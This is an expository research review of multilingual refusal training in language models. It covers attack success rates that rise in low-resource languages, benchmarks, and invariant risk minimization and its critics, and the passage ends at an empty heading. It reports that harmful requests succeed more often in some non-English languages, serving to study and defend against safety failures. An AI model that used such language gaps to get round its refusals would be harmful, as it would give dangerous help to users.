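# Treating languages as training environments for learning invariant refusal behaviour

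## Refusal training and the problem of the unseen language

A large language model is a program that generates text in reply to a prompt. The companies that release such models train them to decline some prompts, such as a request for help with a bank robbery, and researchers call this behaviour refusal. Most of this training happens in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry brief from the Frontier Model Forum on tests for dangerous capabilities, reports that safety training rarely takes place in other languages, and then only in a few with plentiful text. People write to the models in many more languages, and a model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Latvian.

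An unseen language is one that the safety training left out. Whether refusal carries over to it is a case of an older machine learning problem called domain generalization, which is how a system can learn from several sources of data and then do well on a new source without having seen any data from it. A standard example is a program that learns to read X-rays from three hospitals and must then work in a fourth. If languages are treated like the hospitals in this example, the theory may help researchers predict when refusal will carry over and train for it.

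### Training a model to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text, usually in many languages. The pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably refuse any request. It learns to refuse mostly during the fine-tuning that follows, when developers train it on a much smaller set of chosen examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on prompts paired with example answers. If the prompt *x* is harmful, the example answer *y* is a refusal. Training makes the refusal more likely by minimizing −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model assigns to *y* given *x*.

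Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two answers to each prompt, a better one *y*⁺ and a worse one *y*⁻. For a harmful prompt the better answer is a refusal and the worse one complies. The loss for one such example is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}|x)}{\pi_{0}(y^{+}|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}|x)}{\pi_{0}(y^{-}|x)}\right]\right)$$

π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to that copy. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less probable, relative to π₀. Earlier methods trained a separate model to score answers, but DPO does not need one.

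*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) presents RefusEU, an example of refusal training data built for DPO. The dataset has over 4,000 machine-generated harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages, and each prompt comes with a refusal and a harmful answer. A manual audit of 1,200 samples found a valid refusal in every one. The preferred answer is always a refusal, so the data alone cannot teach a model which prompts it should not refuse. Developers also need harmless prompts with helpful answers for that.

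### Scoring refusal

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test prompts that get a harmful answer. A lower rate means a safer model. Krasnodębska and colleagues compute it on 1,400 test prompts per language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Two classifier models label every answer, and a third model settles the cases where they disagree.

A model that declined every prompt would get the best possible attack success rate (ASR), which is zero. Careful studies therefore also report over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that the model declines.

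A model may fail to give a harmful answer because it has not understood the question. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that read both text and images, and found that attacks using text prompts succeeded less often in several languages with little training text than in major languages. The models also rarely refused in those same languages. They had apparently not understood the requests, and a better grasp of the language could have made them more dangerous. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) points out a related problem, that broken grammar can make an answer hard to classify as safe or unsafe.

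Automated judges are also less reliable in some languages than in others. Singapore's AI Safety Institute and partner bodies from seven other countries and the European Union translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and compared automated grading with grading by human experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the two differed materially in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A gap of two or three points between languages may therefore be due to the grader as much as the model.

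### The gap between languages

A high-resource language has a great deal of text available for training, as English, Mandarin and Spanish do. A low-resource language has little, and most of the world's 7,000 or so languages are low-resource. There is no agreed line between the two. Krasnodębska and colleagues count English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource. Polish might well count as high-resource in a study that included languages from Africa and South Asia.

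With that grouping, Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had an average ASR of 2.02% in the high-resource languages and 18.49% in the low-resource ones. The 70-billion-parameter version averaged 1.61% and 4.42%. Size seems to help, although two models are weak evidence for a trend. A third model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, stayed at or below 2% in all 12 languages, so a gap is not inevitable, at least among European languages. It nearly always refused with the same English sentence, whatever the language of the prompt.

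The averages obscure large differences between languages. The small Llama model gave harmful answers to about a third of the prompts in Slovenian and Latvian, but to only 2.25% in Polish, fewer than in Spanish. The larger model did worse in English than in any of the other five high-resource languages. The amount of text available in a language clearly does not fully explain these differences.

The literature review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) finds consistent evidence that models are more vulnerable in languages with fewer resources. In *Global Security Blind Spots*, Migone (2026) tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and counted only requests that a model had handled safely in English. On those requests, the models' average unsafe rates in the other languages ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. Poor translation accounts for some of the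 pattern, since the languages that looked riskiest also tended to have degenerate translations. The figures also don't support a ranking of the models, because nine of the ten changed rank when Migone computed the same quantity in different ways from the same answers.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures refusal of harmful and harmless prompts separately to test whether models simply follow all instructions less well in languages they know badly. As a language's resources shrink, models refuse fewer harmful prompts but often still answer harmless ones, so the failure seems specific to refusal.

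In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and found that 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in the low-resource languages. This is the strongest evidence against the simple view that models are always less safe in low-resource languages. The study used a statistical model, of the kind examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions, to estimate four quantities: a model's general robustness, the hardness of a prompt, the difficulty of a language, and any extra risk a particular prompt carries in a particular language. The fitted model could also predict which responses would be unsafe in a language excluded from the fitting, with an AUC of 0.875, against 0.940 in the main test (0.5 is guesswork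 and 1 is perfect). Failures in a new language therefore have some regularity.

Refusal training can fix only the model itself, but a commercial chatbot usually also has separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers. The Frontier Model Forum considers it unclear whether the weakness outside English lies in the model, in those classifiers or in both.

### What researchers and developers report

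The research literature favours English, as the training does. For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences between 2020 and 2024, and discarded the 28% that were off topic. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Mandarin Chinese, in second place, had about a tenth as much research as English. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language they studied.

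Yong and colleagues also looked at the models that ranked highest on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes. Of the 24 that came with a system report, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 reports described multilingual safety training and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. (One developer may have several of these models.) A developer may have done this work without reporting it, but outsiders then can't tell which languages are unseen.

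The survey by Yong and colleagues also criticises averages, which can hide a model's low score in a single language. It took published harmlessness scores for four older models in up to ten languages and added a column for each model's worst language. ChatGPT had the best average, 85.56, but scored 62.6 in its worst language. PaLM-2 had a lower average, 82.17, but scored at least 70.1 in every language. Vicuna, an open model, averaged 69.32 and scored 18.4 in Bengali.

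Developers' documents from 2026 show more multilingual testing but still mostly report pooled figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests with harmful and harmless prompts in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Answers gave no harmful help on 94.67% of harmful prompts for the model alone and 99.53% in the consumer app, where the company's standing instructions accompany every conversation. Over-refusal rates were 0% and 0.34% respectively. Anthropic grades strictly, and many of the flagged answers discouraged the harm while giving too much practical detail, so these figures are not comparable with the ASRs above. They also combine all seven languages. If each language supplied an equal number of prompts, a model that was perfect in six and safe only 63% of the time in the seventh would also score about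 94.7%. Nothing suggests such a gap, but it cannot be ruled out from the pooled figure.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports over-refusal and a safe completion rate, the share of responses that break no safety policy. Its chapter on model safety does not break results down by language. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* has a line for multilingual safety, which gives the change from the previous model on an automated test. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) tests models from several developers and includes an assessment in 18 languages. By the Frontier Model Forum's count, most benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages.

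### Languages as environments

The vocabulary of domain generalization maps onto refusal as follows.

| Domain generalization | Refusal across languages |
|---|---|
| Environment: a source of data with its own distribution | One language |
| Input | A prompt |
| Label | Refuse or comply |
| Training environments | The languages in the safety training data |
| Test environment | An unseen language |

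The ordinary way to train on several environments is to mix all the data and minimize the average loss. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), or pooled training. If *R*ₑ is the average loss in language *e*, and that language supplies *n*ₑ of the *n* examples, pooled training minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\frac{n_e}{n}\,R_e$$

When refusal training averages the loss over all examples, a language with 90% of the examples gets 90% of the weight. An unseen language contributes nothing to the loss, so any protection in that language is a by-product of training on the others.

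The mapping is imprecise in two ways. First, some answers neither fully refuse nor fully comply. A model can decline the explicit request but still reveal something useful, or, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* notes, go along with a dangerous premise in a way that refusal tests miss. Second, the right label may change with the language because, as Yong and colleagues observe, content that is harmless in one culture can be deeply offensive in another.

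In domain adaptation, unlike domain generalization, the learner has some data from the target domain. Suppose a company has trained a model to refuse in English and French and is worried about Swahili. If it collects Swahili prompts, even without example answers, and uses them to adjust the model, it is doing adaptation. If it translates its English refusals into Swahili and trains on them, Swahili becomes a training environment. Swahili is a test of generalization only if the company does neither.

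Even then, the test is less strict than the textbook one. The X-ray program was trained on no images from the fourth hospital, whereas a language model has usually seen a good deal of Swahili in pretraining, though not Swahili prompts paired with refusals. Meta's report on Llama 3, for example, gives red-teaming results for eight languages, and other developers have since adapted the model to Indonesian, which was not among them. Yong and colleagues argue that stray text in other languages during pretraining can help abilities transfer between languages, so leaving a language out of safety tests is hard to justify. They also find it puzzling that training a model to avoid toxic or biased text transfers well between languages while refusal training does not.

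### Four positions

Researchers who favour invariant risk minimization (IRM) would train a model to find features of a prompt for which the same final decision rule works best in every training language, expecting that rule to hold in a new language too. Critics reply that such methods seldom beat well-tuned pooled training and can fail outright when there are few training environments. Supporters of group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) would minimize the loss in the language where it is highest instead of the average loss across languages. A fourth group argues that transfer depends largely on pretraining, before safety training begins, because pretraining gives many languages a shared internal representation of harmful requests, and refusal carries over wherever fine-tuning connects with that representation.

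No published study appears to have trained refusal with IRM or group DRO using languages as the environments, so the evidence for choosing among these positions is mostly indirect. It bears on three questions:

- Do languages meet the conditions under which the theory promises anything?
- Does safety training in more languages protect the ones left out?
- Does an explicit penalty for inconsistency between languages achieve more than pooled training on the same data?

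## The case for invariance across languages

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) grew out of a statistical method for finding causes, described by Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. The method relies on the relation between a target (the quantity to be predicted) and all of its direct causes staying the same when conditions elsewhere in the system change, as long as nobody interferes with the target itself. The relation between the target and something merely correlated with it may change.

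The method uses this property to identify causes. It tests every possible set of predictors on data from several environments and rejects a set if its relation to the target differs between environments. Only the variables that appear in all the remaining sets count as causes. Peters and colleagues applied it to gene activity, comparing ordinary measurements with those taken after researchers had knocked out other genes. In one case, a gene's activity varied more in the knockout data, but its relation to the activity of a second gene was about the same in both datasets, so the second gene remained a candidate cause.

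A single environment is never enough to identify a cause, and adding environments can only enlarge the set of causes the method can identify. Merging two environments gives each test more data but may shrink that set. The method requires knowing which environment each data point came from, but not how the environments differ. This would be convenient for refusal training, since a prompt's language is usually obvious, while the ways harmful prompts differ between languages are hard to list.

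Researchers can't apply the method directly to a language model, though. It needs variables that mean something individually, unlike the pixels of an image or the word fragments of a prompt. The number of sets of variables also doubles with each added variable, so 30 variables give over a billion sets.

### Cows, camels and alarming words

In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues wanted a version that would work for neural networks. They explain the problem with an imagined program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most camels stand in deserts, so the program can do well by checking whether the background is green. It then fails on a cow on a beach.

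The example comes from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018), which reports that a commercial recognition service missed cows at the seaside. The paper also measures the effect with wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras and 41.04% of pictures from nine others in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal more than halved both error rates, but the rate was still over twice as high at the new cameras as at the original ones, so the background was evidently only part of the problem.

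A cue such as the green background is a spurious feature, meaning its link to the right answer changes between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues propose looking for that change. If 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass and 90% in another, the link between cows and grass is strong but unstable, while the shape of a cow is the same in both. Developers usually shuffle data from all their sources together before training, which discards the evidence of which links are stable.

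In refusal training, the shape of the cow corresponds to the harm a request could do, and the grass to surface features of the prompt, such as alarming words. If most harmful prompts in the English data contain such words and most harmless ones do not, a model can fit the data by reacting to the words. It may then answer a harmful request in a language where it doesn't recognize the alarming words, or where people phrase such requests differently. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues, about adversarial wording, that safe behaviour should depend on a request's intent rather than its surface form.

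### The invariant predictor

Arjovsky and colleagues divide a model into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a decision. The full predictor, *w*∘Φ, applies Φ and then *w*. For refusal, Φ could be the model's internal activations after it processes the prompt, and *w* the final step from those activations to refusing or complying. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021), an earlier application of IRM to language models, makes a similar split, with the main body of the model as Φ and the output layers that predict words as *w*.

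The predictor is invariant across a set of languages if the same *w* is the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of them. Someone who trained a separate classifier for each language on these features could end up with the same classifier each time. For the usual loss functions, this amounts to a condition on averages. If *X* is the prompt, *Y* is the right response and *h* is any feature value that occurs in both language *e* and language *e*′, then

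$$\mathbb{E}_{e}[\,Y \mid \Phi(X)=h\,]=\mathbb{E}_{e'}[\,Y \mid \Phi(X)=h\,]$$

Suppose *Y* is 1 when the model should refuse and 0 when it should comply. Among prompts with the same feature values, the proportion that should be refused must then be the same in both languages. This condition applies only to feature values that occur in both languages, so it has no effect if Φ never gives the same values to prompts in different languages.

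IRM looks for the predictor with the lowest total loss among those that are invariant across the training languages:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

As before, *R*ₑ is the average loss in language *e*. The sum runs over the training languages, *w̄* stands for any classifier, and "arg min" is the set of classifiers that give the lowest loss. Without the condition on the right, the formula would describe pooled training with equal weight for each language. A fair comparison between IRM and ordinary pooled training therefore has to weight the languages equally in both, because otherwise any improvement might come from the equal weighting.

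### IRMv1 and V-REx

The full IRM problem is very hard to solve, because checking a single candidate for Φ means finding the best classifier for every language. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the condition with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^{2}\Big]$$

Here Φ is the whole predictor and produces a score, such as a score for refusing. The classifier *w* is now a single number, fixed at 1, that multiplies every score. The gradient ∇ measures how the loss in language *e* would change if all the scores were scaled slightly up or down. If the gradient is zero in every language, slightly rescaling the scores would not lower the loss in any of them, and the penalty is zero. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

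*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) proposes a simpler penalty, called V-REx, that uses only the losses themselves:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e(\theta)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\{R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\}\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *m* is the number of training languages, and Var is the variance of the losses across those languages. The constant β (unrelated to the β in DPO) sets the strength of the penalty. Training minimises only the total loss when β is zero, and mostly equalises the losses when β is very large. The rationale for the penalty is that a model that relies on a spurious feature will have unequal losses, because the feature is more reliable in some environments than in others.

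V-REx equalizes losses across languages, which can mean raising the lowest one. A developer who used it might have to accept weaker refusal in English in exchange for a rule that also works in other languages. The method also works badly when one language's data is unavoidably harder. If the Latvian prompts include more borderline cases, their loss will stay higher, and V-REx can then push the model to do worse in the other languages to match. IRM avoids this because it compares the best classifier for each language, not the losses. But V-REx can help when only the mix of prompts changes, for instance when the French data has more questions about weapons and the English data more about fraud, while IRM has no expected advantage over pooled training in that case.

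### A worked example

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce the argument to a problem with two yes-or-no inputs. The illustration below applies that problem to refusal. Its error rates are invented and don't describe any real model or language.

In a simple example, half of all prompts should be refused (*Y* = +1) and half should get help (*Y* = −1). The model has two signals, each of which is +1 or −1. *X*₁ is its estimate of whether the content is harmful, and it is wrong 25% of the time in every language. *X*₂ is a surface cue, such as the presence of an alarming word, and it is wrong 10% of the time in the first training language and 20% of the time in the second. The two signals' errors are independent. The model gives each prompt a score *f* and refuses if the score is positive. Its squared loss is ½(*f* − *Y*)².

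Pooled training on equal amounts of data from the two languages produces a score of +0.89 when the content seems harmful and the alarming word is present, so the model refuses. When the content seems harmful but the word is missing, the score is −0.31, so the model helps. When the content seems harmless, the score is −0.89 without the word and +0.31 with it. The model's decision always follows the word, because in both training languages the word is a more reliable signal than the model's reading of the content.

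The invariant rule ignores the cue and gives a score of +0.5 if the content seems harmful and −0.5 if it does not. Among prompts whose content seems harmful, the average of *Y* is 0.5 in both languages, so the same score is best in both. But among prompts where both the content and the cue point to refusal, the average of *Y* is 0.93 in the first language and 0.85 in the second, so a rule that also uses the cue has no single score that is best in both.

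| Rule | First training language (cue wrong 10%) | Second training language (cue wrong 20%) | Unseen language (cue wrong 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 10% errors, loss 0.167 | 20% errors, loss 0.269 | 90% errors, loss 0.985 |
| Invariant | 25% errors, loss 0.375 | 25% errors, loss 0.375 | 25% errors, loss 0.375 |

The pooled rule does better in both training languages but much worse in the unseen one, where its loss is higher than the 0.5 a model would get by giving every prompt a score of zero.

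The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties are both zero for the invariant rule and positive for the pooled rule. Under the pooled rule, the IRMv1 gradient is −0.042 in the first language and +0.042 in the second, so more confident scores would lower the loss in the first and raise it in the second. These gradients cancel out in pooled training, so the rule does not change. The V-REx penalty is positive because the pooled rule's losses in the two languages, 0.167 and 0.269, are unequal.

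An error rate of 90% is extreme, since the alarming word would have to appear mainly in harmless prompts. In a milder case, the cue would carry no information in the new language and be wrong half the time. The pooled rule would then have a loss of 0.576, still well above 0.375. But the pooled rule makes fewer mistakes than the invariant one in any language where the cue is wrong less than 25% of the time. The case for invariance therefore depends on how much such cues change between languages, and the example assumes a large change.

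Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an image version of this problem. The task was to distinguish handwritten digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and the digit's colour was the unreliable cue, with the same error rates as above. Pooled training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but 17.1% in the test environment, where the colours were mostly reversed. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. V-REx did about as well, with 71.5% and 68.7%. A program given only grey images reached 73.0% in the test environment, which is close to the best possible.

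The researchers chose the settings for IRMv1 partly by its performance in the test environment, which a developer worried about an unseen language could not do. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings, IRMv1 still clearly beat pooled training on this problem, although it can fail on closely related ones.

### Constant refusal

A rule that ignores its input can also be invariant. In the example above, a model with no features has the same best score, zero, in every language. Kamath and colleagues show that the only invariant predictors in the example are this constant rule and the rule based on *X*₁. IRM picks the useful *X*₁ rule only because its loss is lower, at 0.375 against 0.5.

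That safeguard fails if every training prompt is harmful, because a model that always refuses is then always right and has the lowest possible loss in every language. Always refusing is also invariant, so IRM, IRMv1 and V-REx would not penalise it, and neither would pooled training. A dataset of refusals alone, such as RefusEU, therefore can't show whether invariance helps.

There is some evidence that models learn refusals in a way that depends little on the prompt. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) compares training on one fixed refusal sentence, one fixed but unrelated sentence, and safe answers written for each prompt. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the unrelated sentence. Fixed wording alone doesn't make a model refuse everything, since the model can still learn from harmless prompts when to use the sentence.

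A developer needs harmless prompts in every training language. Suppose the English data is half harmful and half harmless, and the French data is all harmful. The rule "refuse if the request is harmful or in French" then makes no mistakes in either language, and neither penalty would rule it out. Unequal proportions cause a milder form of the same problem. If 90% of the French prompts and 50% of the English ones are harmful, French itself becomes a cue for refusal. It would also help to include harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

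### The argument from truth

Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the IRM paper, renewed the case for invariance that November in *Against All Likelihood*. The paper objects to training language models only to predict probable text, because a statement can be frequent and false. If the training text said often enough that Berlin was the capital of France, a model would learn to say so. People come to believe a claim when they hear it from many independent sources, and Lopez-Paz thinks that models should likewise rely on what stays the same across environments. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who defined objective facts as those invariant under all admissible transformations, such as a change of observer.

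*The Invariance Principle*, a book by Lopez-Paz from the same year, warns that a perfect training score does not prove that a network has learned a good rule. It suggests that networks learn a simple pattern that fits most of the training examples and memorize the exceptions. For example, a network can memorize the few cows on beaches in its training data and still mistake a new one for a camel. A language model could similarly refuse every harmful prompt in its training data by reacting to alarming words and memorizing the harmful prompts that lack them.

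According to the essay, evidence that IRM outperforms pooled training has been limited, partly because the optimization is difficult and partly because of the labels. A label such as "cow" or "refuse" carries very little information, so many different rules fit the same labels. Language models write out whole answers and often their reasoning. If the reasoning is faithful, it shows whether a decision rested on a spurious cue.

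Lopez-Paz therefore proposes to look for invariance when a model answers a question, not during training. The model lists contexts that might change the answer, such as personas, academic disciplines, ways of framing the question or languages. It answers the question once in each context and then extracts what the answers have in common. If they have nothing in common, it should decline to answer. When there is a common answer, developers could then fine-tune the model on it.

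The essay reports no experiments and does not discuss refusal. A test of refusal based on its procedure might put the same request to a model in six languages. If the model refused in five and complied in the sixth, the language probably affected the decision. But if it gave a harmful answer in all six, the comparison would not reveal the error, and Lopez-Paz accepts that a single model's answers cannot expose errors shared by its whole training corpus. He also warns that with too many contexts the answers may have nothing in common.

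Lopez-Paz considers one main objection, that enough training data would cover every correlation in every environment and make a special method unnecessary. Lopez-Paz replies that the world keeps producing new environments. This reply is weaker for languages, whose number is more or less fixed, although people keep finding new ways to phrase harmful requests. And for most languages there is no large store of unused text to add to the training data.

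### What the position predicts

If the invariance view is right, adding more varied languages to the safety training should improve refusal in the languages left out. Each added language gives another chance to expose a cue that does not hold everywhere. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a predictor which is invariant across the training environments is invariant across all of them if the environments are varied enough and number more than

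$$d-r+\frac{d}{r}$$

where *d* is the number of input dimensions and *r* is the number of independent dimensions that the representation keeps. With 100 input dimensions and 50 kept, that means at least 53 environments. The authors call this result pessimistic, and two environments were enough in their experiment with coloured digits. They were unable to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear models, which include all language models.

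How much the data varies between languages matters more than the number of languages. Two random halves of one dataset are not separate environments, because every cue is equally reliable in both. Translated data may have a similar weakness. If a developer makes French training data by translating the English prompts, any cue that survives translation will predict the right response equally well in both languages, so comparing them will not show whether the cue is spurious.

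The position also predicts that training that keeps the languages separate and penalizes differences between them should protect unseen languages better than pooled training on the same data, though it may do somewhat worse in the training languages, as in the experiment with coloured digits. This prediction is the stronger test of the position, because pooled training should also benefit from more languages. Arjovsky and colleagues note that if some rule makes no mistakes in any environment, pooled training can find it, though it may need data from a great many environments.

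They also expect pooled training to do well when the labels are human judgements of the input itself, since people tend to judge the same input the same way wherever it comes from. Most refusal labels are of this kind, because whoever writes or checks the example answers decides from the prompt whether the model should refuse. They expect pooled training to have more trouble when data is scarce or when the inputs in different environments do not overlap. Low-resource languages have little data, and their inputs do not overlap with those in other languages, at least in the words used.

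## The case that invariance methods do no better than pooled training

Critics of IRM mostly share its goal, a refusal rule that depends only on the harm in a request. They object that IRM, like pooled training, often fails to find such a rule, so adding the IRM penalty complicates training and provides little extra protection.

### How many languages IRM needs

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed IRM on artificial data whose structure they had defined themselves. Each example begins with a label *y*, which is +1 or −1 (for refusal, "refuse" or "comply"). The label then sets the averages of two groups of features:

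$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

Here 𝒩(*m*, *s*²*I*) is a bell curve centred on *m* with the same variance *s*² in every direction. The invariant features *z*_c behave the same way in every environment. The centre and variance of the spurious features *z*ₑ depend on the environment *e*, so a cue may point strongly to refusal in one language, weakly in another and away from it in a third. The learner receives the two groups of features only mixed together, but it has unlimited data from each environment, so any failure must come from the method rather than a shortage of data.

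If the mixture and the model are linear, IRM's best solution is the correct invariant rule only when

$$E>d_e$$

where *E* is the number of training environments and *d*ₑ the number of dimensions of the spurious features. With twelve training languages, a developer could rely on IRM only if the prompts had at most eleven independent cues whose meaning changed with the language. Rosenfeld and his co-authors expect complex data to have far more such dimensions than environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had already proved that enough environments guarantee success for linear models. The new result is that IRM goes wrong when there are too few.

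With too few training languages, IRM can learn a rule that relies on unstable cues. Suppose the training languages are English and French, and there are two equally noisy cues, alarming words and prompt length. In English, alarming words have strength 2 and length has strength 1. In French the strengths are reversed. Neither cue is stable, but their sum has strength 3 in both languages, so the same classifier on the sum is best in both and meets IRM's test for invariance. The sum also carries extra information about the label, so a rule that includes it has a lower training loss than the correct rule, and IRM selects it. Adding a third language in which both cues had strength 1 would rule out the sum, because its strength there would be only 2. Each new language adds an equation that a combination of cues must satisfy, and some combination can satisfy them all until there are more languages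 than cues. The same threshold applies to V-REx.

Other methods need fewer environments on the same kind of data, so the threshold comes from IRM's objective rather than the problem itself. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) looks directly for the features that change between environments. In refusal terms, its first algorithm averages the features of the harmful prompts in each language, discards the directions in which those averages differ, and runs pooled training on what remains. It needs as many environments as IRM. The second algorithm compares the spread of the features instead of their averages, and needs only two environments if the spurious features vary more in one than in the other.

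Two of the three critics co-wrote a similar reply, *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021). Its method removes spurious dimensions in rounds, using a fresh group of environments for each round. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of *d*ₑ, the number of spurious dimensions, so doubling *d*ₑ adds a fixed number of environments. The theory does not support pooled training, because Chen and colleagues also prove that pooled training can do worse than chance when the spurious features reverse and there are no more environments than spurious dimensions.

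Both replies assume that the features of harm have the same distribution among harmful prompts in every language, as well as the same relation to the label, which is all IRM assumes. These algorithms could therefore discard a genuine sign of harm that is more common in one language than in another.

### Languages far from the training data

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for nonlinear models, which include language models. They construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training data and applies the pooled rule, which uses all the features, everywhere else. Almost every training example falls in the first region, and with 100 spurious dimensions and a suitable boundary, only about four in a million fall outside it. The IRMv1 penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction, so it is practically zero for this predictor. The number of examples needed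 to distinguish the predictor from the correct rule grows exponentially with the number of spurious dimensions.

If a new environment is far enough from all the training ones, nearly all its inputs fall in the second region, and the predictor behaves as if pooled training had produced it. If the spurious features there strongly indicate the wrong label, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time. Such a model would judge requests by their harm in all twelve training languages but by alarming words in a language unlike any of them, and no test in the training languages would reveal this. When the new language resembles the training ones, pooled training should already do well, so on this argument IRM adds nothing in either case.

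The theorem shows that such a predictor exists and that the objective barely penalizes it, but not that training would produce it. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that a model can in effect memorize them. This requirement is less reassuring for languages than for photographs, because languages share few words.

### A penalty that prefers the wrong rule

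IRMv1, the version of IRM that researchers can run, may fail even with only two features and unlimited data. In the earlier example, the model's reading of the content, *X*₁, was wrong 25% of the time, and the alarming word, *X*₂, was more reliable in training. Kamath and colleagues also studied a case where the content is the more reliable signal. *X*₁ is wrong 10% of the time in every language, while *X*₂ is wrong 20% of the time in the first training language, 25% in the second and 90% in the test language.

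| Rule | Score: harmful content, alarming word | Score: harmful content, no alarming word | Loss, first training language | Loss, second training language | Loss, test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Pooled training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Linear form of IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

As its penalty weight λ grows, IRMv1 moves steadily from the pooled rule towards the linear form, which it becomes when λ is very large. The linear form depends on the alarming word even more than pooled training does, and has the highest loss in the test language. (The paper gives pooled training's loss in the test language as 0.28, but the scores it reports work out to 0.30.)

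All three rules follow *X*₁ when the threshold for refusing is zero, so they refuse the same prompts and differ only in confidence. At a higher threshold, such as 0.4, the linear form would answer requests that seem harmful but lack an alarming word, while the pooled rule would still refuse them.

This happens because IRMv1 only approximates IRM. True IRM requires each score to mean the same thing in every language, while IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the scores by the same number would lower the loss. In this example, the linear form's high scores are slightly too high and its low scores too low, and these errors cancel, so the rule passes the check. Adding more languages may not help. The gradient changes linearly with the error rate of *X*₂, so a rule that passes the check at two error rates passes it at all of them. The linear form therefore chooses the same bad rule no matter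 how many training languages a developer adds, as long as *X*₂ is wrong less than 28% of the time in each.

When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on a coloured-digit version of the problem, IRMv1 did only about as well as pooled training. This was a milder failure than in the calculation.

Sampling error can also make the linear form fail. In another example, *X*₁ is wrong 25% of the time in all three training languages, while *X*₂ is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The linear form finds the right rule when it has the exact rates. When the researchers changed the rates by half a percentage point or less to imitate a finite sample, it gave every prompt a score of zero. An error of half a point in a 25% rate is typical of a sample of about 7,500 prompts, and RefusEU has little more than 4,000 harmful prompts per language. A moderate λ is less sensitive to these errors than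 a very large one, but someone has to choose its value.

### Repairing the penalty

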